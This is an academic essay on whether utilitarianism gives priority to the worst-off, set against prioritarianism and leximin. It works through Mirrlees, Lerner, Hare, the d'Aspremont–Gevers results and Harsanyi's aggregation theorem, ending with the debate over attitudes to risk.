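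Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* describes a creature that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Suppose we have a pile of unowned resources, and any amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the creature a year of agony. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the creature should get the whole pile. If so, it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

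Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster still seems so objectionable. There may be a limit to how well a life can go but none to how badly. In that case, the happy monster we picture gains less than Nozick stipulates, and a utilitarian would refuse to feed it. Alternatively, we may object because Nozick's monster is already well off, which is a prioritarian reaction. Chappell suggests that utilitarians could treat that reaction as a useful heuristic, or regard prioritarianism as a minor variant of their own view.

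The prioritarian explanation is awkward for anyone who says that utilitarianism already gives priority to the worst-off. If the two monsters really would gain equally, a utilitarian must feed both or neither, while a prioritarian can help the suffering one and turn the happy one away. (Prioritarians have a monster of their own. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with the problem of someone so badly off that giving him the slightest relief would justify great harm to everyone else.)

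### Who does the work?

So far we have assumed that the resources to be divided already exist. When people have to produce them, differences in how well people work also matter, and can make the most able person the worst off.

Edgeworth noticed this in 1879 and concluded that the people most capable of work should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than everyone else. The economist James Mirrlees gives a modern version in *The economic uses of utilitarianism*, with two people, Tom and Dick. They get the same welfare from the same income and hours of work, but Tom produces twice as much per hour.

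Suppose Tom and Dick each have 16 waking hours, Tom produces 2 units an hour and Dick 1, and each man's welfare is the logarithm of his consumption plus the logarithm of his free time. If they live separately, each works 8 hours, and Tom is better off because he has 16 units to Dick's 8. To maximise total welfare, a planner would have Tom work 10 hours and Dick 4, and give them 12 units each. Tom would then be worse off than Dick, with the same consumption but half as much free time. Under Mirrlees's more general assumptions, Tom works more than Dick, receives less income and has less welfare.

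In the utilitarian ideal, the people who are good at producing things would work for the people who gain most from consuming them. Someone with a severe disability might be bad at producing things and also gain little from consuming them, so they would have little work to do but could also have little to live on.

Mirrlees does not regard this as an objection. He says that he had no earlier moral opinion about Tom and Dick, and that a valuable moral theory should sometimes surprise us. The surprising result is easier to accept for Tom, who is overworked, than for Sen's disabled person, who has a small income as well as a disability.

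A real planner would also have trouble identifying Tom, because Tom would do better by pretending to be no more productive than Dick. If the planner removes this incentive by making sure Tom is no worse off than Dick, the best plan gives them equal welfare, although Tom still works more. If the planner can see only how much each of them produces, Tom may end up better off than Dick. Mirrlees concludes that utilitarians are most likely to recommend equality as the least they can offer able people without destroying their incentive to work, which is a very different reason from concern for the worst-off.

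### When nobody knows who gains more

Differences in capacity for welfare are even harder to observe than differences in skill. Someone who gets √x units of welfare from x units of resources will make the same choices, including choices between gambles, as someone who gets half as much welfare from the same resources. Mirrlees accepts that economic behaviour cannot settle how to compare one person's welfare scale with another's, although he thinks other evidence can help.

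The economist Abba Lerner built an argument for equality on this ignorance in *The Economics of Control* (1944). Suppose we know that one of two people gets twice as much welfare from any income as the other, but have no idea which. If we give 80 of 100 units to the person we guess benefits more and 20 to the other, total welfare is 11.2 if we guess right and 8.9 if we guess wrong, for an average of 10.1. Equal shares give 10.6 either way. Because marginal utility diminishes, the unequal split loses more welfare when we guess wrong than it gains when we guess right.

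This is a good argument, and it applies to most decisions about ordinary income, since tax offices can't measure people's enjoyment. Equal incomes also always satisfy the milder version of Sen's axiom. But the argument supports equal division rather than priority to the worst-off, because a disabled person who is worse off on an equal income gets nothing extra.

Even the equal share is best only if we don't know who gains less. If we become 75 per cent confident that it is B, the share for him that maximises expected total welfare falls from 50 units to 34. At 90 per cent it falls to 25, and at certainty to 20. So on Lerner's argument, B gets less as the planner becomes surer that he gains less, and many disabilities are easy to see.

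Edgeworth had responded differently to the same lack of knowledge, writing that we should be very cautious in applying the principle that everyone counts for one until there was a science of measuring pleasure. Lerner's position is more convincing when we have no evidence about who gains more, but Edgeworth thought we already had some.

### Envy and moral education

R. M. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), gives two utilitarian reasons for a fairly high degree of equality. One is diminishing marginal utility. The other is that inequality tends to produce "envy, hatred and malice", which make people's lives worse. Hare is convinced that, given both reasons, utilitarians will not have to support extreme inequality in any actual modern society.

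Envy could in principle outweigh A's advantage over B, but nobody has shown that it does. Mirrlees knew of no estimates of how much inequality affects people's welfare, and he thought that envy tends to disappear when people examine it closely. This matters for Hare because he counts only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. Hare could answer that envy hurts while it lasts, and that even a clear-headed person wants to avoid being hurt. But then he should reduce inequality where people resent it most, which may not be where people are worst off. A millionaire who bitterly envies a richer neighbour might gain more from greater equality than a disabled person who has stopped comparing himself with anyone.

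Hare has a more ambitious reply to cases like Sen's. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, people rely on fairly simple principles that they learned early and feel strong repugnance at breaking. When they are calm and have time and full information, they can work out which act would do the most good, and also which simple principles to teach. Hare expects these principles to include principles of justice. He says philosophers should give little weight to bizarre examples when choosing them, because principles for daily life have to suit the cases people are likely to meet.

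This is a reasonable way to deal with a utility monster. It is much less convincing for disability, which is common enough that anyone choosing principles for a real society would have to consider it. A utilitarian educator might still teach people to help disabled people first, because otherwise they would neglect them or persuade themselves that disabled people need little. Hare denies that such a principle is a mere rule of thumb, since people feel no guilt about breaking rules of thumb. He is right that people who held the principle would feel guilty about breaking it. But its justification would still be that teaching it does the most good, and Hare says that such principles should change as circumstances change. When two of them conflict, or a case is highly unusual, he says we should return to the calculation that gave B 20 units.

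### Rules that favour the badly off

Other philosophers use the calculation only to choose rules, then judge acts by those rules. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that the rule with the best effects on welfare would give people equal incomes after tax, with supplements for special needs, useful incentives and some other social purposes. People could understand such a rule, it would protect them against misfortune, and they would not have to prove how much they enjoyed their money.

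Those advantages might outweigh the welfare lost by ignoring individual differences. In the 100-unit example, equal shares put the total about 5 per cent below its maximum, and giving B 60 units puts it about 9 per cent below. If a rule of helping disabled people made everyone feel secure about their own future, that security could easily make up for losses of that size.

The supplement for special needs works best for the B who needs medicine, since he gains a lot from it. The B who gets half as much welfare from everything has no such need. He keeps an equal share only because a rule that singled him out would be hard to apply or would frighten people. If officials could easily identify people like him, and the public did not mind, a rule with an exception for them would produce more welfare. His equal share therefore depends on keeping the rules simple, since Hare says that a utilitarianism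 whose rules can be as detailed as we like is practically equivalent to judging each act by its own results.

Brad Hooker's version protects B more firmly. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker judges acts by the moral code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. When he compares the results of different codes, he gives some extra priority to the well-being of the worst-off. That priority is part of his standard for choosing the rules, so he does not derive it from total welfare.

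## Can a sum of welfare favour those with the least welfare?

Hooker had to build priority for the worst-off into his standard because adding up welfare does not provide it. Facts about money, medicine and envy cannot provide it either, because they affect only which outcomes we can bring about and how much welfare each person has in them. Once we know those amounts, the outcomes are ranked by total welfare alone.

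### Moving welfare and adding welfare

Utilitarianism violates the Pigou–Dalton principle because it treats the welfare distributions (10, 2) and (7, 5) as equally good. A utilitarian might not be troubled by this, since being indifferent to a transfer is different from opposing it, and real transfers nearly always change the total. But the problem also arises when the totals differ.

Suppose now that, in Nagel's example, the second child's life goes better by 20 units wherever the family lives, perhaps because he has a gift for music that will make him happy anywhere.

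| | City | Suburb | Worse-off child | Higher total | Prioritarian, g(w) = −1/w | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | (20, 10) | (25, 9) | Second | Suburb, by 4 | City | City |
| Second child gains 20 everywhere | (20, 30) | (25, 29) | First | Suburb, by 4 | Suburb | Suburb |

The extra 20 units appear in both totals, so the suburb still leads by 4. But the second child is now the better-off one in both places, so the −1/w prioritarian and the defender of leximin, who both give priority to the worse-off child, switch to the suburb. The utilitarian sided against the worse-off child before and now sides with the worse-off child, both times because one child would gain 5 units and the other would lose 1.

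An untreatable pain that lowers someone's welfare by 5 units whatever happens is a negative constant of this kind, which is why it made no difference to how a utilitarian would divide 100 units of resources.

Together, the two arguments prove that no rule that depends only on how much each person gains or loses between two outcomes can satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, whether or not the rule is a sum. Under such a rule, adding a constant to one person's welfare in both outcomes never changes the ranking. If the rule satisfies the principle, it ranks (7, 5) above (10, 2). It must then also rank (7, 25) above (10, 22), which only adds 20 to the second person's welfare in both outcomes. But the first person is now worse off than the second, and moving 3 units from the second person to the first turns (7, 25) into (10, 22), so the principle requires the opposite ranking.

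Suppose, as the most favourable case for the utilitarian, that the worst-off person always gained the most from help. A utilitarian would then always help her first, but her low welfare would not be the reason. If we raised her welfare by the same amount in every outcome, enough to make her the best-off person alive, a utilitarian would still help her first, because she would still gain the most.

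### Comparing levels and comparing differences

Social choice theory studies how to turn facts about individuals into a single ranking for a group. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) treats principles in this field as limits on information. Each principle rules out some kinds of fact, so the ranking must stay the same when only those facts change. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 1977) uses this approach to compare the sum with leximin.

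Suppose we can compare how much different people gain or lose in welfare, but not their levels of welfare. We can say that the first child would gain five times as much from the suburb as the second would from the city, but not which child is better off. We could then add a different constant to each child's numbers and still represent everything we can compare.

Or suppose we can compare levels of welfare but not differences, so we can say who is better off than whom but not by how much. We may then rescale the numbers however we like, as long as we treat everyone's alike and keep them in order. Replacing every w with −100/w, for example, turns the city into (−5, −10) and the suburb into (−4, −11.1). The second child is still worse off in both places and still does better in the city, so leximin still ranks the city higher. The suburb had the higher total before, but now the city does, by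 −15 to −15.1. Ranking outcomes by total welfare therefore requires comparable differences, while leximin requires comparable levels.

These assumptions about information largely determine which rule we can choose. If only differences in welfare can be compared between people, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that an impartial rule has to be the sum. We can see why by returning to (10, 2) and (7, 5). Since levels can't be compared between people, we may add 5 to the second person's number in each pair, which gives (10, 7) and (7, 10). These are the same two levels with the people swapped, so an impartial judge must call them equally good, and therefore must also call (10, 2) and (7, 5) equally good.

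This works for any two outcomes with equal totals. If there are more than two people, we take them two at a time. If we also accept that an outcome is better when someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome with the higher total is always better. The theorem also assumes that a comparison between two outcomes does not depend on people's welfare in a third. D'Aspremont and Gevers remark that utilitarianism's lack of concern for how welfare is distributed is "built in" to the assumption about information.

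If only welfare levels are comparable, all that matters in a conflict between two people is the order of four numbers, such as 9 < 10 < 20 < 25 for Nagel's children. We can turn these into any other four numbers in the same order by stretching the scale. So if the worse-off person wins one such conflict, she must win all of them, however little she gains and however much the other person loses. This assumes that the welfare of unaffected people makes no difference. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude the alternative, that she always loses, with a minimal requirement of equity.

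An argument that they credit to the economist Peter Hammond then leads to leximin. If we again include Nagel's third child, who has the same figures as the first, the suburb is (25, 9, 25) and the city is (20, 10, 20). We can get from the suburb to the city in two steps. The first lowers the first child to 20 and raises the second to 9.5, and the next lowers the third to 20 and raises the second to 10. Each step settles a conflict between two people in favour of the worse-off one, so each is an improvement. With smaller steps, the same argument would work against a million healthy children. Anyone who always favours the worse-off person in conflicts between two people must therefore also favour her against any number of better-off people.

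*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a 1978 result by Deschamps and Gevers for groups of three or more, where we can compare both levels and differences of welfare. Suppose a rule is impartial, counts any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, meets the minimal requirement of equity and disregards people whom the choice does not affect. It must then either be leximin or follow the total whenever the totals differ. This rules out prioritarianism, although prioritarians accept all of those conditions.

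An example from *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) helps to explain why. Suppose (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good. If we halve the unit of welfare and shift the zero so that 10 stays where it was, the same outcomes become (10, 10) and (6, 18). If the unit and the zero are arbitrary, these must be equally good too. But for a prioritarian, a loss from 8 to 6 matters more than a loss from 10 to 8, and a gain from 14 to 18 matters less than a gain from 10 to 14, so (6, 18) must be worse than (10, 10).

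Prioritarians therefore need to know more about welfare than who is better off and who gains more. A meaningful zero, such as the level at which a life is barely worth living, would help. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, points out that the zero can be arbitrary if the function g changes along with it, just as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit produces the same room temperature. But whatever number we use, it has to correspond to something about how people's lives are going.

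### Three tests and a tie-break

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main rules by three tests: the Pigou–Dalton principle, separability and continuity. Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare of people who are equally well off in both. For example, if (6, 6, 1) is better than (9, 4, 1), then (6, 6, 50) must be better than (9, 4, 50), because only the first two people's welfare differs within each pair. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in everyone's welfare.

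The table includes three rules not yet discussed. A generalised Gini rule weights people by their welfare rank, for example by counting the lowest level three times, the next twice and the highest once. A sufficientist rule gives absolute priority to people below some threshold of welfare and adds up welfare above it. Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold gives the same absolute priority, but also gives extra weight to worse-off people above the threshold.

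| Rule | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total welfare, with leximin to break ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientism | No | Yes | No |
| Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold | Yes | Yes | No |

A generalised Gini rule violates separability because its verdict on a policy can depend on the welfare of someone the policy doesn't affect. Suppose a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick stays at 70. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from lowest welfare to highest, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10 instead, the policy lowers the score from 230 to 228, because Able is no longer the worst-off and his gain is multiplied by 2 instead of 3.

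Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (3, 9) above (3, 7), but taking any amount from both people in (3, 9), however small, reverses the ranking. Among rules that depend only on people's welfare, treat people impartially and count any gain to one person as an improvement if no one else loses, only the prioritarian ones pass all three tests.

The second row of the table is a version of a proposal by the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he observed that people can share the same total of happiness in many ways, and that maximising the total does not choose between them. He held that utilitarians need a further principle of distribution for such cases, and favoured equality. Blackorby and Bossert call rules weakly utilitarian if they always rank a larger total above a smaller one and differ only in how they rank equal totals.

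Sidgwick's tie-break satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which shows how weak that principle is. The tie-break ranks (7, 5) above (10, 2), but if the transfer wastes even a hundredth of a unit, (10, 2) has the larger total and ranks higher. The tie-break also requires comparing people's welfare levels to identify who is worse off, which ranking by total welfare does not. If 20 is added to the second person's welfare in both distributions, the totals remain tied, but (10, 22) now ranks above (7, 25). Even this slight priority to the worse-off therefore comes from the principle Sidgwick added.

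### Is priority a mistake about measurement?

So far we have taken the welfare numbers as given. The philosophers John Broome and Karsten Klint Jensen used the problem of measuring welfare to question whether prioritarians have a distinct view.

According to Rabinowicz, Broome and then Jensen objected in the 1990s that prioritarians need a way to measure a person's welfare, w, independently of its contribution to the value of the outcome, g(w). Both doubted that there is one. Broome held at the time that the size of a benefit is the same thing as how much it counts in deciding which outcome is better. If so, g(w) is the correct measure of welfare, and prioritarians are utilitarians who measure welfare incorrectly.

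Broome and Jensen's objection is the best one to the argument so far, but if it succeeds, it shows that utilitarianism gives no priority to the worst-off. If −100/w is the true measure of welfare, the second child gains 1.1 units from the city and the first child gains 1 unit from the suburb. The total is higher with the city because the worse-off child gains more, and his gain gets no extra weight. Moving a unit of welfare, measured this way, from one child to the other would leave the total unchanged, and adding a constant to one child's welfare in both places would leave their ranking unchanged.

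Prioritarians reply that we can judge how much a change benefits someone before we decide how much it matters. Parfit, for example, supposes that each extra year of life is an equal benefit. Ten more years would then be as good for someone who would otherwise die at 70 as for someone who would otherwise die at 30, but we could still think it more important to give them to the person who would die at 30. Broome later gave up his account of the size of a benefit. In a 1999 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, he grants that it makes sense to say that a given amount of good would be better if it went to one person than to another.

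It is harder to show that the distinction applies in a particular case. A utilitarian can say that ten more years of life are a larger benefit to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would die older, so the younger person comes first without any extra weight for being worse off. To tell this explanation from the prioritarian one, we would need one ordering of how much various changes benefit a person and another of how much they add to the value of the outcome. Rabinowicz doubts that we can make such demanding comparisons often enough. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, still questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

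Utilitarians also need a measure of welfare, and Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that talk of a total presupposes much more than comparable numbers for people's levels of welfare. But utilitarians, unlike prioritarians, can accept a measure on which the size of a benefit is just how much it counts. Broome concludes in *Lessons from economics* that the burden is on prioritarians to say how they measure welfare.

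### Otsuka's only child

One natural way to measure welfare is to look at gambles. Suppose getting one outcome for sure is better for someone than an even chance of a better one and a worse one. We might infer that the worse outcome would lower her welfare by more than the better one would raise it. Repeating this for many gambles gives her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a set of numbers whose expected value she maximises when she chooses rationally in her own interest. Broome calls this argument weak on its own, because risk to her welfare may be bad for her in itself, but he thinks a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi makes it much stronger.

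Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, argues that prioritarians cannot use this measure. He imagines that Nagel's family has only one child, who is equally likely to develop a severe disability or stay healthy. The parent must choose a home before anyone knows which will happen. On Parfit's figures, the child's expected welfare is 15 in the city and 17 in the suburb. If those figures are based on what the child would rationally prefer for his own sake, he would prefer the suburb. The −1/w prioritarian must still choose the city, as in the case with two children, because the bad outcome gets the same extra weight. But here no sibling has a competing claim, so the prioritarian would override the child's rational preference without benefiting anyone else.

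Otsuka then gives the decision to an aunt who has to act before she can ask the boy what he wants. This removes a parent's special duties and the boy's actual wishes from the case. Parfit agreed that it would be implausible to treat people in ways they could not rationally choose, but he thought the boy could rationally choose the city because it would help him if he turned out to be badly off. Otsuka replies that if the boy's own interests made the city the rational choice, the city would have the higher expected welfare on this measure, contrary to the example's stipulation.

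The reply works only if gambles are the right measure of welfare. A prioritarian who measures welfare in years of good life, say, can accept that a rational person might prefer 40 years for certain to an even chance of 20 or 65, although the gamble offers more years on average. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) discusses a broader approach, which assigns comparable numbers to combinations of a person's circumstances and preferences. Any such measure would need its own defence, and prioritarians who simply stipulate the numbers, as Parfit did, have not given one.

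Rabinowicz offers prioritarians a way to keep the measure based on gambles. He treats the extra weight as purely moral, so it does not affect how good a gamble is for the person who faces it. The suburb can then be better for the only child even though the city is morally better. But when everyone faces a gamble like his, the option that gives each person the best prospects can still be worse overall.

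## Does rational choice under risk require the sum?

The conflict between what is best for each person in prospect and what is better overall is the basis of the most influential argument for adding up welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told his readers to add people's gains and losses together but never explained why they should add them. Harsanyi offered an explanation in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, he built it from the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. (He also had an argument about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone, which needs separate treatment.)

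### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80). Harsanyi assumes that expected utility theory applies both to how good a prospect is for each person and to how good it is overall.

Expected utility theory requires that we can compare any two prospects and that the comparisons are transitive. It also requires independence, which means that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect. It requires continuity too, which means that a small enough chance of something worse can always be worth taking to get something better. If a person's prospects satisfy these conditions, we can give her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the prospect with the higher expected utility is better for her.

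The remaining premise, ex ante Pareto, connects the two kinds of evaluation. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one prospect is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall value of a prospect, V, is a weighted sum of its expected utilities for the N people:

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N

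Here u₁ is the first person's expected utility and a₁ is a positive weight. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves this using little more than the arithmetic of probabilities. A shortened version of the proof needs only two people, Ann and Bob, whose utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let V(a, b) be the overall value when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set V(0, 0) to 0.

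Consider two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0), so Ann and Bob do well or badly together. In the split toss, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b), so one does well at the other's expense. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall:

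½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, V(a, b) equals V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

We still need V(a, 0). By the definition of her utility scale, having a for certain is exactly as good for Ann as a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob is at 0 in either case, so the two are equally good overall, and V(a, 0) is a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives:

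V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

This is a weighted sum, and the result extends to more people by adding them one at a time. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992.

The weights could still favour Ann. To prevent this, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If Ann and Bob swap levels, the sum must stay the same, so moving from one level to another must add as much to Ann's weighted utility as to Bob's. We can then use a single function h to turn anyone's welfare into utility, and the value of an outcome is h(w₁) + h(w₂) + … + h(w_N).

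This ranks outcomes by total welfare only if the graph of h is a straight line. In that case, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. Broome named this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli.

### What priority costs

If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, prioritarians must reject at least one of Harsanyi's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with a coin toss that affects two people, Carlie and Dave.

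| | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Carlie 80, Dave 20 | Carlie 20, Dave 80 | 50 |
| Certainty | 50 each | 50 each | 50 |

The Pigou–Dalton principle ranks 50 each above the gamble's outcome, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The certainty is therefore better by dominance across states, the principle that an option is better if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. But Carlie and Dave each have an expected welfare of 50 under both options, so the options are equally good by ex ante Pareto. Anyone who accepts the Pigou–Dalton principle has to give up either dominance or ex ante Pareto. A utilitarian can keep both, because every outcome in the table has a total welfare of 100.

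Carlie and Dave can each lose a lot of expected welfare. The square-root prioritarian ranks 46 each above (80, 20), and so by dominance must choose 46 each for certain, although both people would expect 4 units more from the gamble. A −1/w prioritarian would accept any certain level above 32 in place of the gamble, and a defender of leximin any level above 20.

Prioritarians have a good reason to accept at least some of this drawback. We know that the gamble will leave someone at 20, but not who. If we found out, we would choose the certainty, whether it was Carlie or Dave. It would be odd to choose differently just because we don't know the name. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto along these lines, saying that we should decide as we would with full information.

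### Before or after the coin lands

Ex post prioritarians add up g(w) within each outcome and then take the expected value of these totals. With the square root as g, the gamble scores 13.4 and the certain option 14.1. This version satisfies expected utility theory and dominance but violates ex ante Pareto. Ex post prioritarians can accept that the joint and split tosses in Harsanyi's proof are equally good, but they reject the next step, because a gamble that is just as good for Ann as a certain level of welfare can still be worse overall.

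Rejecting that step has consequences even when nobody is certain to lose. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) discusses an example by the philosopher Toby Ord. One option is a coin toss that leaves two people at 4 each or at 100 each. The other leaves them at 36 and 49 for certain. The toss gives each person an expected welfare of 52 and always leaves them equal. Yet its expected square-root score is 12, while the certain option scores 13. The ex post prioritarian therefore chooses the certain option, which is unequal and gives both people lower expected welfare.

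Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument does not help here, because with full information we would choose the toss if it was going to yield 100 and the certain option otherwise. The ex post prioritarian is being cautious with other people's welfare, which is harder to defend when taking the risk would give all of them better prospects.

Alexandrie recommends a version that avoids this result. It replaces each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. With the square root, the outcome (36, 49) is as good as 42.25 each, so the toss, at 52, is better. The outcome (80, 20) is as good as 45 each, so this version still prefers 46 each for certain to the gamble on Carlie and Dave. It violates ex ante Pareto where someone is sure to end up worse off than someone else, but not where everyone is sure to end up equally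 well off.

Its disadvantage is that what we should do can depend on the welfare of people the choice does not affect. Suppose Ann could have either 40 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0. If Bob is at 0 regardless, this version favours the gamble, by 12.5 to 10. If Bob is at 100 regardless, it favours the certain 40, by 66.6 to 62.5. It is hard to see why Ann should take the risk only if Bob is at 0.

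Ex ante prioritarians instead apply g to each person's expected welfare. They satisfy ex ante Pareto, since they count the gamble and the certainty as equally good for Carlie and Dave. But they violate dominance, because they prefer the gamble to 49 each for certain even though they judge either result of the gamble to be worse than (49, 49). After the coin lands, a square-root prioritarian would exchange the result for 46 each, so Carlie and Dave could both end up with 46 after the prioritarian had turned down 49 for them.

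The ex ante version does explain why fair chances matter. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) used fair chances to question whether overall value follows expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson explain the objection with two patients who have an equal claim to one kidney. Giving the kidney to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann outright. But many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

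Suppose the kidney raises a patient's welfare from 0 to 1. Ex post prioritarians, like utilitarians, score both procedures at 1. Ex ante prioritarians who use the square root score the outright gift at 1 and the toss at about 1.4, because they take the square root of each patient's expected welfare before adding, and the toss gives each patient an expected welfare of 0.5.

A defender of independence could reply that being denied a fair chance is bad for Bob. The outcomes would then differ in welfare, and the toss would be better without any change to the theory. But someone who thinks the unfairness matters even if it makes Bob's life no worse has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. In any case, Diamond's objection gives little support to priority for the worst-off, because one patient goes without a kidney either way and the toss doesn't make that patient's life any better.

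### The Sen–Weymark critique

Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these were the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that the theorem has no "independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

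John Weymark developed the critique in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that even the additive form of the result has no moral significance because it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, if all utilities are positive, squaring everyone's expected utility keeps each person's prospects in the same order, but overall value becomes the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. The original numbers are convenient for expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't show that they measure how well someone's life is going.

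The objection matters because people may be averse to risk in welfare itself, as distinct from risk in money, which diminishing marginal utility can explain. Suppose an even chance of 80 and 20 units of welfare is only as good for Carlie as 45 units for certain, and that in general h is the square root. If the same is true of everyone, Harsanyi's sum becomes √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √w_N, which is the square-root prioritarian's formula.

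The conflict between ex ante Pareto and dominance then disappears. The certain 50 is better than the gamble for both Carlie and Dave, so both principles favour it. Ord's example also loses its force, because an even chance of 4 and 100 is only as good as a certain 36. The certain option is therefore better for the person who would have 49 and no worse for the person who would have 36. The utilitarian now violates ex ante Pareto, by choosing the gamble over a certain 46 each although the gamble is worse for both.

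This argument comes closest to deriving priority for the worst-off from premises that do not mention it. It needs only Harsanyi's premises, impartiality and a common aversion to risk in welfare. But those premises do not include the principle of maximising total welfare, and the conclusion contradicts that principle, so a utilitarian cannot use the argument to show that utilitarianism gives priority to the worst-off.

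The argument also depends heavily on how people should regard risk. If everyone's utility were the square of their welfare, so that they loved risk, the same theorem would rank (80, 20) above (50, 50). Some risk aversion seems more plausible than none, since Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest in reply that if everyone must have the same attitude to risk, neutrality has a special claim because it is symmetrical. That is a reason to prefer neutrality to an arbitrary degree of risk aversion, but it doesn't make the gamble seem any better.

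A mild aversion to risk would not be enough to favour the city for Nagel's two children. An even chance of 20 or 10 would have to be better for a person than an even chance of 25 or 9. The function −1/w gives that result, but it also makes an even chance of 80 or 20 no better than a certain 32. Leximin cannot be derived this way at all, because its counterpart for a single person would be to refuse any risk of a slightly worse result, however small the chance and however great the possible gain, and continuity rules that out.

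### When people differ about risk

This all assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk in welfare. If how good a gamble is for someone depends on her own attitude, that assumption is very unlikely to hold. Cibinel reports that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and dominance are enough to require summing individuals' utilities, where each individual maximises the expected value of her own utility. If people's attitudes to risk differ, the functions that turn their welfare into utility also differ.

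This result holds on the Risk-Priority View, a recent interpretation of Harsanyi's theorem. The view distinguishes welfare from utility and transforms each person's welfare by a function that depends on that person's attitude to risk. It is impartial in the sense that a person's identity doesn't matter. If two people swapped attitudes to risk, the weights given to their gains and losses would also swap. But the view is inconsistent with the stronger principle that two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

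Suppose Alda likes risk in welfare and Bruno dislikes it. The premises do not settle how to compare their utilities, so a defender of the view must choose a scale. One proposal gives extra weight to cautious people when they are badly off and to risk-lovers when they are well off. For example, Bruno's utility might be 10√w and Alda's w²/150, where w is welfare. A person who is neutral about risk gains one unit of utility from each unit of welfare. Bruno gains utility at that rate when his welfare is 25, and Alda does when hers is 75.

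If Alda and Bruno are both at 16 and we can raise one of them to 25, helping Bruno is worth 10 and helping Alda about 2.5. If both are at 75 and we can raise one to 84, helping Bruno is worth 5 and helping Alda 9.5. In each case they start at the same level, the benefit is 9 units of welfare, and no risk is involved. Yet we should help Bruno when both are badly off and Alda when both are well off.

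Defenders of the view argue that we can justify the proposed policy to both Alda and Bruno. Suppose the bad and good situations are equally likely, and the two have to agree on a policy in advance. Tossing a coin each time would give each of them an equal chance of 16, 25, 75 or 84. The proposed policy gives Bruno an even chance of 25 and 75, and Alda an even chance of 16 and 84. Everyone's expected welfare is 50 under both policies. Bruno prefers the proposed policy because it is safer, and Alda prefers it because it is riskier, so neither has reason to object.

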